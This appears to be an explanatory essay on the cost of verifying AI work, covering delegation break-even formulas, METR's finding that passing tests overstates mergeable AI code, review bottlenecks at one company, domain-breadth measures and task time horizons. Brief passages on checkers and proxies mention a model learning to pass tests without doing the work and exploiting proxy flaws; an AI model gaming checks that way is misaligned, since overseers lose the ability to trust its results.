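Kwa and colleagues collected the review times because an AI system is only worth using if the total cost, including review, is lower than the cost of having a maintainer do the job. Suppose a maintainer can do a job by hand in T minutes and review an AI system's attempt in R minutes, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If the maintainer redoes rejected work by hand, delegating takes R + (1 − p)T minutes on average. That is less than T when

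p > R / T.

Delegating a job breaks even when the AI's success rate equals the review time divided by the time the job would take without the AI. If review takes 3.5 minutes, delegating a 20-minute job saves time when the AI succeeds more than 17.5% of the time, but a 5-minute job requires a success rate above 70%.

The calculation assumes that review is always accurate, that AI labour is free, that writing the request takes no time, and that the maintainer's own work needs no review. In many workplaces, the last assumption makes delegation look worse than it is. If a colleague would also spend R minutes reviewing the maintainer's version, the threshold falls to R / (T + R).

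Assuming perfect review makes delegation look better than it is. Let t again be the share of correct results that the reviewer accepts and f the share of wrong ones. Suppose that each wrong result that gets through costs D extra minutes, on top of redoing the job. Delegation then saves time when

ptT > R + (1 − p)fD.

The table shows the thresholds for R = 3.5. The last column assumes that t = 0.9, f = 0.2 and D = 60, so a missed mistake takes an extra hour to track down.

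| Time to do the job by hand | Perfect review | Perfect review, with handmade work reviewed too | Fallible review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 41% | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 17.5% | 15% | 52% |
| 235 minutes | 1.5% | 1.5% | 7% |

With fallible review, the threshold for the 20-minute job triples. Most of the increase comes from the damage caused by missed mistakes. If D were zero, the threshold would be only 19%. The figures for the 235-minute job are probably too low, because such a large change is likely to take more than 3.5 minutes to review.

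METR's results on six tasks show how easily delegating short jobs can take more time than it saves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one 5-minute task in all five attempts, averaged 0.45 on another, and scored zero on the other four. At the average review time, one attempt at each task would take 21 minutes to review and save at most 10 minutes of work. A single success on the 235-minute task would have more than made up the difference.

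People don't always redo rejected work from scratch. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), none of 15 AI-written changes reviewed by hand was ready to use. With p = 0, the formula implies that delegating such work can never save time. But METR estimated that a person could repair the changes in 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for those that passed the project's tests. If review takes 3.5 minutes and repair takes 26, delegation saves time on any job that would take more than about half an hour by hand. If review takes half an hour, the job would have to take nearly an hour by hand.

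### Spreading the cost of a checker

An automated checker can make each verdict almost free, but someone has to build it. If building it costs S, it delivers N verdicts, and each additional verdict costs m, then

cost per verdict = S / N + m.

Suppose an engineer spends two weeks, or 4,800 minutes, on a test suite, and each run takes 0.1 minutes of someone's attention. Over 100 verdicts, the suite takes an average of about 48 minutes of human time per verdict, far more than a maintainer's 3.5-minute review. Over 10,000 verdicts, the average falls to about 0.6 minutes. The suite takes less time per verdict than the review after about 1,400 verdicts, provided it is equally reliable.

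N is the number of verdicts, so a system that makes 50 attempts at each of 200 problems uses the suite 10,000 times. An expensive checker can therefore be worth building for training a model, which takes many attempts, but not for a question that comes up once. N is hard to predict because the suite may go out of date when the code changes, or a model may learn to pass it without doing the work properly.

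### When passing the tests isn't enough

METR (2026) tested whether a test suite can replace a maintainer's review. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source software projects that grades each proposed code change by running tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 issues. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they decided whether they would merge it into the project's main code.

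Maintainers can disagree with one another or with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, which assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the test pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one.

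The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality and others for breaking other code or not fixing the issue. How much the difference matters depends on the standard of success. Untidy code may be acceptable in a script that a researcher runs once, but a script that doesn't do what it should is useless even if it passes the tests. Pickiness about style doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though. Even when METR counted every change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the scores were roughly half the test scores.

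The choice of check also affects estimates of what models can do. METR estimated how long a task takes a human if Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete it half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. METR is confident that the difference is large, but not of its exact size, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

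METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automated tools. The difference also varied between projects, from 18 points in one to 43 in another, so a team can't simply apply METR's average to its own tests.

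The tests seemed to wrongly reject changes less often than they wrongly accepted them. Maintainers reviewed some of the changes that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. The sample was small and wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. Still, the results suggest using tests as a filter before human review. If 40% of attempts fail the tests, skipping those cuts a maintainer's average review time from 3.5 to 2.1 minutes per attempt. The time saved would then match the two weeks spent on the test suite after about 3,700 attempts.

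### When review can't keep up

A review that takes a few minutes can still become a bottleneck if there are enough results to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

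The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total tripled, these percentages imply that about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before had a human review with a comment, and about nine times as many had no human review.

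This makes verification cost harder to measure. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have been checking less of the code, but a manager who recorded only the average time per review might conclude that the code had become easier to check.

The company's spending also gives a rough price for AI labour, which the break-even calculation treated as free. In April 2026, the company spent an average of $856 on one AI coding tool per developer who submitted code, or roughly $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, that is the cost of nearly 12 minutes of an engineer's time. Adding this to a 3.5-minute review would raise the break-even success rate for a 20-minute job from 17.5% to about 75%. A typical small task should cost less, because the company set no spending limits and many of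 its pull requests were probably larger than a 20-minute job.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues call these measures "short-horizon proxies", which miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, and its review figures show a trend but don't isolate the cause.

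*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts this kind of bottleneck. In its model, the cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost to verify it depends on human time and experience. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into a "Runaway Risk Zone", where companies have an incentive to use AI systems without adequate checks. At the software company, writing code sped up much more than reviewing it, which fits the first part of this account. None of the measures ran long enough to show whether hidden harm followed. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate either cost from data.

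### Delay

Verification can take seconds with a test suite or months with a trial, and it may take years to learn whether a research agenda or a long-range forecast was right.

Some delay comes from waiting for a reviewer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for size, although they didn't go through more rounds of revision. More reviewers could shorten this kind of delay, but not the wait for an outcome that depends on future events, so a team should record the two separately.

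*Some Simple Economics of AGI* puts latency inside the verification cost:

c_H = wage × feedback latency / experience.

The paper argues that whoever approves a result remains responsible for it until its correctness is known. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was a mistake. Including the delay makes sense for liability, but a single number doesn't show whether the checker needs more staff or more time. The formula also gives verification a cost near zero whenever feedback is nearly instant, which leaves out the labour of reading and judging a result. Dividing by experience treats an expert's early judgement as equivalent to a faster outcome, but the judgement is a prediction of that outcome.

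Delay matters even when waiting takes no labour. Someone who gets a verdict in ten seconds can revise a method hundreds of times a day, compared with only twice a year if each verdict takes six months. Running many trials at once produces more verdicts, but none arrives in time to improve the other trials. Unverified work also accumulates during the wait. If a system completes 50 experiments a day and the verdict on its method takes 90 days, it will have completed 4,500 before anyone learns that the method was flawed.

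### Testing an early proxy

Teams that can't wait for the real verdict usually rely on an early proxy, such as a pilot study or an expert's opinion. The proxy must correlate with the later verdict, but that correlation may disappear when people change how they produce the work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, gives the example of peer review, where reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. This did little harm while good writing took effort. Now that AI can produce competent prose, polished text no longer separates good papers from bad ones.

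To test a proxy, a team needs results with both an early and a late verdict. The METR study is a good model. Its early verdict was whether a change passed the tests, and its late verdict was the maintainers' decision. The judges who give the late verdict shouldn't know the proxy's verdict, though METR's maintainers knew that the changes had passed an automated grader. The judges should also assess some work of known quality, as METR's did with the human-written changes, to show how noisy the late verdict is. The team also needs to follow up some of the results that the proxy rejected, to find out how much good work it is throwing away.

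The team should also test the proxy in the way they plan to use it. A proxy that is accurate for ordinary results may fail when a system generates a hundred candidates and submits the highest-scoring one, because that candidate may have scored well by exploiting a flaw in the proxy. For the same reason, the team should repeat the test after training a model on the proxy's scores.

When results take years to arrive, a proxy for them can often be tested only on past cases. Someone who wants to judge ten-year forecasts early, for example, could use the forecaster's accuracy on one-year questions as a proxy. To test it, they could take forecasters who answered ten-year questions a decade ago and check whether those who did better on short questions also did better on the long ones. The result would be reasonable evidence about human forecasters but weaker evidence about a new AI system, which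 may have learned to answer short-range questions in ways that don't help with long-range ones. Testing the proxy on that system's own forecasts would take another ten years, by which time the team would probably be using a different system.

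## Breadth as the number of knowledge domains a solution uses

A study that combines programming with clinical medicine has more breadth than a change to a program, because it draws on more knowledge domains. A reviewer who can check the program change in four minutes may be unable to check the study, however long they spend.

Breadth is easy to confuse with depth, which is how advanced the knowledge of one domain has to be. A proof in number theory may take ten years of training in a single branch of mathematics, while organising a school trip takes a little first aid, law and geography. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, had a language model rate O*NET tasks on 35 parameters, each from 1 to 10, and averaged these in groups of five. Their "Domain Knowledge" score covers education, experience and specialised knowledge of a particular field, so it mostly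 measures depth. The parameter closest to breadth is "skill diversity", but it belongs to their "Complexity" score, along with time pressure and the consequences of errors. If a task's skill diversity rose from 2 to 10 and nothing else changed, its Complexity would rise by only 1.6 points. The single parameter is therefore a better measure of breadth than the Complexity score, though a variety of skills isn't quite the same as a variety of knowledge.

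Breadth is also separate from novelty. A routine house survey draws on construction, law and electrical engineering, while an unfamiliar chess problem requires only chess.

A task can also vary from one instance to the next without being broad. A help desk may get one question about tax and another about printers, but each question needs only one domain. Some scoring rubrics merge this kind of variability with breadth. Finally, generality describes the system that does the work, so a model that can answer questions in forty fields can still work on a task that needs only one.

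### Counting domains

To count the domains a solution uses, a rater chooses a list of domains and sets a threshold for how much knowledge counts as using one. Without a threshold such as "knowledge beyond secondary school", basic reading and arithmetic would count in almost every task.

The choice of list can reverse which of two tasks counts as broader. One task might be to write ten questions that test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining prescription drugs. The writer has to know the drugs, how they interact chemically and how anxious patients describe their symptoms. A second task might be to check the building plan of a data centre against fire regulations. The coarse list in the table comes from ADeLe, a set of test items for language models, which has five knowledge scales: applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, and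 everyday knowledge. The fine list comes from O*NET, which has roughly thirty knowledge areas.

| List | Questions about drugs | Check of the building plan |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 3: applied sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities | 1: applied sciences |
| Fine | 3: Medicine and Dentistry, Chemistry, Psychology | 4: Building and Construction, Engineering and Technology, Public Safety and Security, Law and Government |

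The drug task spans more domains than the building task on the coarse list but fewer on the fine one. Neither list is wrong, but the coarse one puts medicine, law and most engineering into a single domain.

O*NET's list is also coarse in places because it covers the whole labour market. It separates construction from engineering but has only one area for computing. An AI safety team would probably need a list that divides machine learning more finely. People tend to make the most distinctions in the field they know best, so a list written by biologists would make biological work look broad. The team should therefore use the same list for every task it compares.

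A task can have several solutions, each with its own domain count. An engineer might trace a fault in a batch of computer chips through the physics of the material, or through statistics on earlier failures. If the score is meant to describe what the task requires, the rater should take the lowest count among the solutions that meet the standard of success, just as required autonomy is a minimum. The solution that someone actually used may draw on more domains than necessary.

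### Weighting domains by their share of the work

Suppose a project spends 70% of its working time on machine learning and 10% each on statistics, law and psychology. The count is 4, although most of the work is machine learning. Two formulas take the shares into account. If p_i is the share of domain i, then

entropy-based number = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

inverse Simpson number = 1 / Σ p_i².

The expression inside the first pair of brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty about the domain of a randomly chosen hour of work. The sum in the second formula is the probability that two randomly chosen hours belong to the same domain. *Betweenness and Diversity in Journal Citation Networks as Measures of Interdisciplinarity* (2017) notes that economists use this sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration. Both formulas equal the plain count of domains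 when all shares are equal, and both approach 1 as one domain's share approaches 100%.

In the example, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94, and exp(0.94) is about 2.6. The inverse Simpson number is 1 / (0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9. It is lower because squaring the shares gives the small ones less weight.

Neither number reflects the fact that statistics is much closer to machine learning than law is. Rao–Stirling diversity does, by including the distance between each pair of domains:

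Δ = Σ p_i p_j d_ij.

The sum runs over all pairs of domains, in both orders. If d_ij is scaled from 0 for identical domains to 1 for completely different ones, Δ is the average distance between the domains of two randomly chosen hours of work. According to *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013), Rao first proposed the measure in 1982 for mathematical biology, and Stirling suggested it in 2007 as a general measure of diversity in science, technology and society. The 2013 paper uses the distance between two journals on a map of scientific journals, divided by the map's diagonal. A safety team would have to use a similar existing map or ask people to estimate the distances.

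The next table uses a distance of 0.2 for related domains and 0.9 for unrelated ones. In the first row, only machine learning and statistics count as related.

| Work | Count | Entropy-based number | Inverse Simpson number | Rao–Stirling diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% machine learning; 10% each statistics, law and psychology | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.33 |
| Equal shares of four related domains | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.15 |
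| Equal shares of two unrelated domains | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.45 |

Rao–Stirling diversity ranks the two unrelated domains highest, even though their count is half that of the others.

In Stirling's framework, diversity has three components: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly they are represented) and disparity (how different they are). *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) explains that each is necessary but not sufficient. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects that the Rao–Stirling formula has only two factors, the distances between categories and a Simpson-type term that mixes variety with balance, so a high value could mean that the work uses many domains or that it uses a few evenly. One remedy is to report the components separately, as *Interdisciplinarity and research on local issues* (2013) did to find out whether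 they had different effects.

Shares can also understate the importance of a domain that takes little time, which matters for delegation. If a project takes 99 hours of machine learning and one hour of law, its entropy-based number of domains is about 1.06, close to that of a single-domain project. But if the project can't go ahead without the legal answer, a system that knows no law can't complete it alone. Shares are still more useful for estimating how much of a task a one-field system could do, but the plain count is more useful for deciding whether it could do the whole task.

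### ADeLe

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is the most developed attempt to score the knowledge that test items require. The 2025 preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced it. *Nature* has since published the study, according to Microsoft's project page, *ADeLe*, but the figures here are from the preprint.

The battery contains 16,108 text items from 20 benchmarks. Each item has a level on 18 demand scales. Eleven of these cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the item is and how long it takes a competent person. Each item also has a separate score for how hard it is to guess the right answer.

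The levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5+. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. The researchers chose the levels so that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, or one in 1,000 at level 4. A rubric describes each level and gives three example items. GPT-4o used the rubrics to score every item.

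To test the rubrics, the researchers drew 50 items for each scale, 900 in total. Three people from a group of five rated each item independently. They then met to discuss the items on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled the rest by majority vote. The researchers compared this consensus with GPT-4o's ratings.

| Scale | Agreement among people | Agreement between GPT-4o and the consensus |
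|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 18 scales | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The first column uses r_WG, an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones. Researchers usually treat 0.7 as good agreement. The preprint describes the second column as r_WG in one place and as a rank correlation in another. Of all 18 scales, the two with the lowest agreement among people are knowledge scales. The researchers attribute disagreements partly to gaps in the raters' own knowledge and to cultural differences.

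These figures may be too low for counting domains, though they are acceptable for rating levels. On a six-level scale, random ratings have a variance of about 2.9, so an r_WG of 0.70 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9, or nearly one level. If a domain counts only at level 4 or above, a one-level difference between raters can change whether it counts. The five raters also wrote the study and probably knew the rubrics better than most users would, so agreement among outsiders could be lower.

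The researchers then tested whether the scores predict success. For each of 15 language models, they trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate from an item's 19 numbers whether the model would answer the item correctly. They compared this predictor with two that used the question's text. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

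The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. A predictor that does no better than chance scores 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor had not seen in training | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
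|---|---|---|---|
| The individual items | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels had little or no advantage on familiar kinds of items, but a larger one on new benchmarks. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, with an average error of 0.04 compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned model. The AUROC fell more on new benchmarks for models trained to reason at length. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers think one cause is a shortage of items hard enough for the strongest models. That shortage is likely worse for the models of late 2026.

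None of this shows that breadth makes items harder. The predictor used the level on each scale, not the number of domains, and the researchers report that six of the scales gave comparable predictions. An item could be hard only because it requires a high level of knowledge in one science.

A rater can still use ADeLe to measure breadth by setting a threshold, such as level 4, and counting how many of the five knowledge scales reach it. The separate levels keep depth distinct from breadth, and anyone can apply the published rubrics to new items at low cost. But the count can't exceed five, and it ignores most of the distinctions that matter in AI safety. Mathematics, statistics, logic and computer science all belong to the formal sciences, so a project that needs specialists in all four would get a count of 1.

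The levels can't serve as shares in the diversity formulas either. An item at level 4 in medicine and level 2 in law isn't two-thirds medicine, because by the rule of thumb a hundred times fewer people could meet the medical demand than the legal one.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied ADeLe's approach to jobs, but they concentrated on core abilities such as memory and communication and left out specialist skills. They found it impractical to rate individual instances of workplace tasks, because employees would have to do it across all their activities and suitable datasets mostly don't exist. Instead, they asked 410 employees how important each ability was for their work. The answers are relative weights, so they don't show what level of an ability a task requires.

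### Finding out which domains a solution used

Raters can estimate breadth from a task description, but they can also look for evidence in finished work.

A research paper's breadth is usually measured from its reference list. Each cited journal belongs to one or more categories, and the formulas above use each category's share. This works better for large collections of papers than for single ones. *Interdisciplinarity and research on local issues* warns that the diversity score of a single article is too noisy to be reliable. If a paper has 20 references, one extra citation changes a domain's share by about five percentage points. Researchers also often don't cite knowledge that their readers take for granted. A biologist who uses a standard statistical test, for example, may not cite a source for it. Much AI safety work, such as code for an experiment, has no reference list.

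Another way to count domains is to look at the expertise of the people who did the work. If a lawyer, a statistician and a programmer worked on a project, it probably drew on three domains. But the programmer may also have known the statistics, and the lawyer may have joined only because company policy required it. Asking people which fields they used avoids some of these errors. Prunty and colleagues argue that domain experts can judge well what their own work requires, even though they may be poor at predicting how an AI system will perform. The same reasoning supports asking them about knowledge, although they may leave out knowledge they use without noticing.

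The most direct evidence that a solution uses a domain comes from removing that domain and seeing whether the solver fails. It is hard to delete one field from a trained language model without damaging others, but a team could run the experiment with a solver that depends on outside help. For instance, a person with general training could consult seven specialists who each answer questions only about their own field. The team would withdraw one specialist at a time and measure how often the person still succeeds.

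This procedure can miss a domain when another can replace it. In the example of the faulty chips, the engineer needs either the physicist or the statistician, so removing only one of them makes no difference and both look unnecessary. The team should therefore look for the smallest group of specialists that is sufficient for success. With seven specialists there are 128 possible groups, so trying each group 20 times would take 2,560 runs. Few teams could do that many, but they could start with the full group and remove specialists one at a time until the solver needs everyone who is left. The result might not be the smallest possible group.

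### Does breadth matter for a broadly trained model?

The main objection to using breadth is that a language model already knows something about almost every field. Prunty and colleagues write that its factual knowledge is vastly broader than any individual human's. People find broad tasks hard because each field takes years to learn and specialists have trouble understanding one another. A model trained on text from all these fields has neither problem, so the number of domains may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for it.

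A task with more parts gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model handles each part correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five parts of a task right only 77% of the time. This is true whether the parts come from five domains or one, so it doesn't show that breadth itself makes a task harder. To isolate the effect of breadth, an experimenter would have to compare tasks with the same number of parts and the same depth but different numbers of domains. Combining domains may cause difficulties of its own, for example when two fields use the same word differently, but the ADeLe results don't settle whether it does.

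I think the objection is largely right about the difficulty of tasks for general models. Breadth still matters for the two decisions that follow.

The first is whether to give a task to a system that its developers have deliberately restricted to one field. Such a system lacks the broad knowledge on which the objection relies. If a task needs four fields, the team has to find four restricted systems and someone to combine their results, or use a general system. The team should record the names of the domains as well as their number, because a system restricted to chemistry can't do a task that needs only law, even though the count is 1. The restriction and the count also have to use the same list of domains. A system limited to "formal sciences" could still write software, design experiments on other models and analyse the results, which is a wide range of work for an AI company.

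The second decision is who should check the result. A supervisor may not know every domain the model draws on. By ADeLe's rule of thumb, one person in 1,000 can answer an undergraduate-level question in a given domain. If knowledge of different domains were independent, one person in a million could do so in two domains and one in a billion in three, or about eight people in the world. The real numbers are much higher because people who know one field often know related ones, so the distance between domains matters. A team can easily find someone who knows both statistics and machine learning, but may struggle to find someone who knows both machine learning and pharmacology.

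The usual alternative is a panel of specialists, which costs more and can miss mistakes that take knowledge of more than one field to spot. Suppose an AI system designs and analyses a test of a chatbot's advice about prescription drugs. A pharmacologist confirms that the questions describe real interactions, and a statistician confirms that the error rate follows from the answers. Both may miss that the questions come mostly from young patients, who seldom take several drugs at once. The statistician doesn't know that age matters here, and the pharmacologist didn't check how the sample was drawn.

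A second language model could cover all the fields at once and may well catch this kind of mistake. But models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own, as the experiments on verifier gain showed. The people responsible would also still need a way to judge whether the second model was right.

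## Required autonomy as length of the action sequence

A task may draw on a single field and produce a result that anyone can check in a minute, yet still require someone to work alone for days. For example, tracing an intermittent fault in a large program requires little besides programming skill, but it may take two hundred actions, each depending on what the last one revealed. People measure this part of required autonomy by the length of the action sequence, using at least four different units.

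| Unit | What it measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | How long a person takes to finish the task | The person's skill and knowledge of the project |
| Tool calls | How many commands an agent issues | How much a single command can do |
| Dependent decisions | How many choices rest on the result of an earlier one | What the rater counts as one choice |
| Running time between human inputs | How long an agent works before a person steps in | The speed of the model and the rules about approval |

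Even a small job can have very different lengths depending on the unit. One of the issues that Kwa and colleagues took from METR's own code repository asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 93. An agent that opened and edited the files one by one would make at least 20 tool calls, but it could also make all ten changes with a single script. The job has perhaps two or three dependent decisions, because the files don't depend on one another once the worker knows what the comments should say. The running time between human inputs might be a few seconds if someone has to approve each edit, or the whole run if nobody does. Only the two working times were measured; the other lengths are rough estimates from the description of the job. The three models in the experiment failed all of their roughly 30 attempts, which is less surprising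 if the task is counted as 93 minutes long rather than 5.

Running time between human inputs depends mostly on the system and its permissions. A faster model or a manager who asks for more frequent reports shortens it without changing the work. The number of tool calls depends almost as much on the agent, since better tools can replace many calls with one. The number of decisions that depend on earlier ones comes closest to what sequence length is supposed to mean, but two raters will get different counts unless they share a rule for what one decision is. Human working time is easier to measure and applies equally to a legal memo and a software repair. It is only a proxy, though, because someone can copy figures by hand for three hours without making any decision that depends on another.

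### How a time horizon works

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Human working time is a score for a single task, while the time horizon describes a system's performance across many tasks.

Kwa and colleagues first timed contractors and METR staff over more than 800 task attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The tasks ranged from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes 3 seconds, to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes 8 hours. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average and earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others.

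The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If two people take 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts the success of AI models better than the ordinary average, because human times tend to vary by similar factors in both directions. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, since people often fail at those tasks more than half the time. When a task has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates its length.

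An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve for that agent:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. Fitting the curve to the agent's results gives h and β. At t = h, the formula gives p = 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, so doubling the length of a task always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, which keeps a large family from dominating the result.

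The horizon for any other success rate follows from the same formula:

horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. With a flatter curve, such as β = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

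METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with regularly updated results, explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can run by itself for two hours, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

### Current values and their limits

In a March 2026 analysis, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, compared with about 2 hours and 17 minutes for the August 2025 model GPT-5. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also warns that the chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and it lists some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without a horizon.

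The suite has only about 230 tasks, and none takes longer than 30 hours. A strong model's 50% horizon therefore lies near the edge of the data, where results on very easy tasks can move it. To show this, METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on short tasks, the procedure could fit a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public had an even larger effect, lowering the same model's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

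In a January 2026 note on the limitations of the method, METR emphasised that its error bars are wide. It estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are fairly similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Tasks that take a human an hour can therefore vary widely in difficulty for an AI system. On one set of paid freelance programming jobs, a model's success didn't correlate at all with the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours it takes. METR doesn't explain why.

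According to the same note, horizons at 99% reliability cannot be measured without much better benchmarks. Measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect system could not reach 99%. This matters for work in which a single failure has serious consequences, because a 50% horizon tells us little about which tasks a system can do almost every time.

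Another limitation is that none of the tasks involve repeated interaction with a person. METR notes that if an AI system had a time horizon of three years, it would be unclear whether it could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works completely alone. The human time would be the same, but the required autonomy would be very different.

### Whose working time

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the four repository issues that both groups attempted. Some contractors had to find out what a particular tool was or remind themselves of a statistical method.

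The models did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. This makes some sense, since agents, like contractors, start without knowledge of the project. A newcomer's time is probably the better guide to whether an agent will succeed, though four issues are thin evidence. The break-even calculation for delegation still depends on the maintainer's time, so it helps to record both times, along with what each person knew at the start.

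In recordings of 50 timed attempts, people working on 5- to 15-minute tasks spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks this short may therefore get different lengths only because one has longer instructions.

Even with a well-defined group of workers, a single timing is imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If one person takes an hour on one task and another person takes two hours on a second, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the first task is really the longer one. Four timed attempts per task would reduce the factor of three to about 1.6. A rater with only a few timings should therefore use broad categories, such as minutes, hours, days and weeks.

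### The constant-failure model

Like a task with many parts, a long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If the agent gets each of n steps right with probability q regardless of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, the probability of success is

q^n.

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will complete 100 steps only about 37% of the time. To complete all 100 steps 99% of the time, it would need to be right 99.99% of the time at each step.

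Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to human working time. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work that a human would need, its success rate is

p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is again the 50% horizon. It now works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If the task is twice as long, the success rate is squared. How someone divides the task makes no difference, since one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed. The table compares this model with the logistic curve for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

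| Human working time | Logistic curve, β = 1 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

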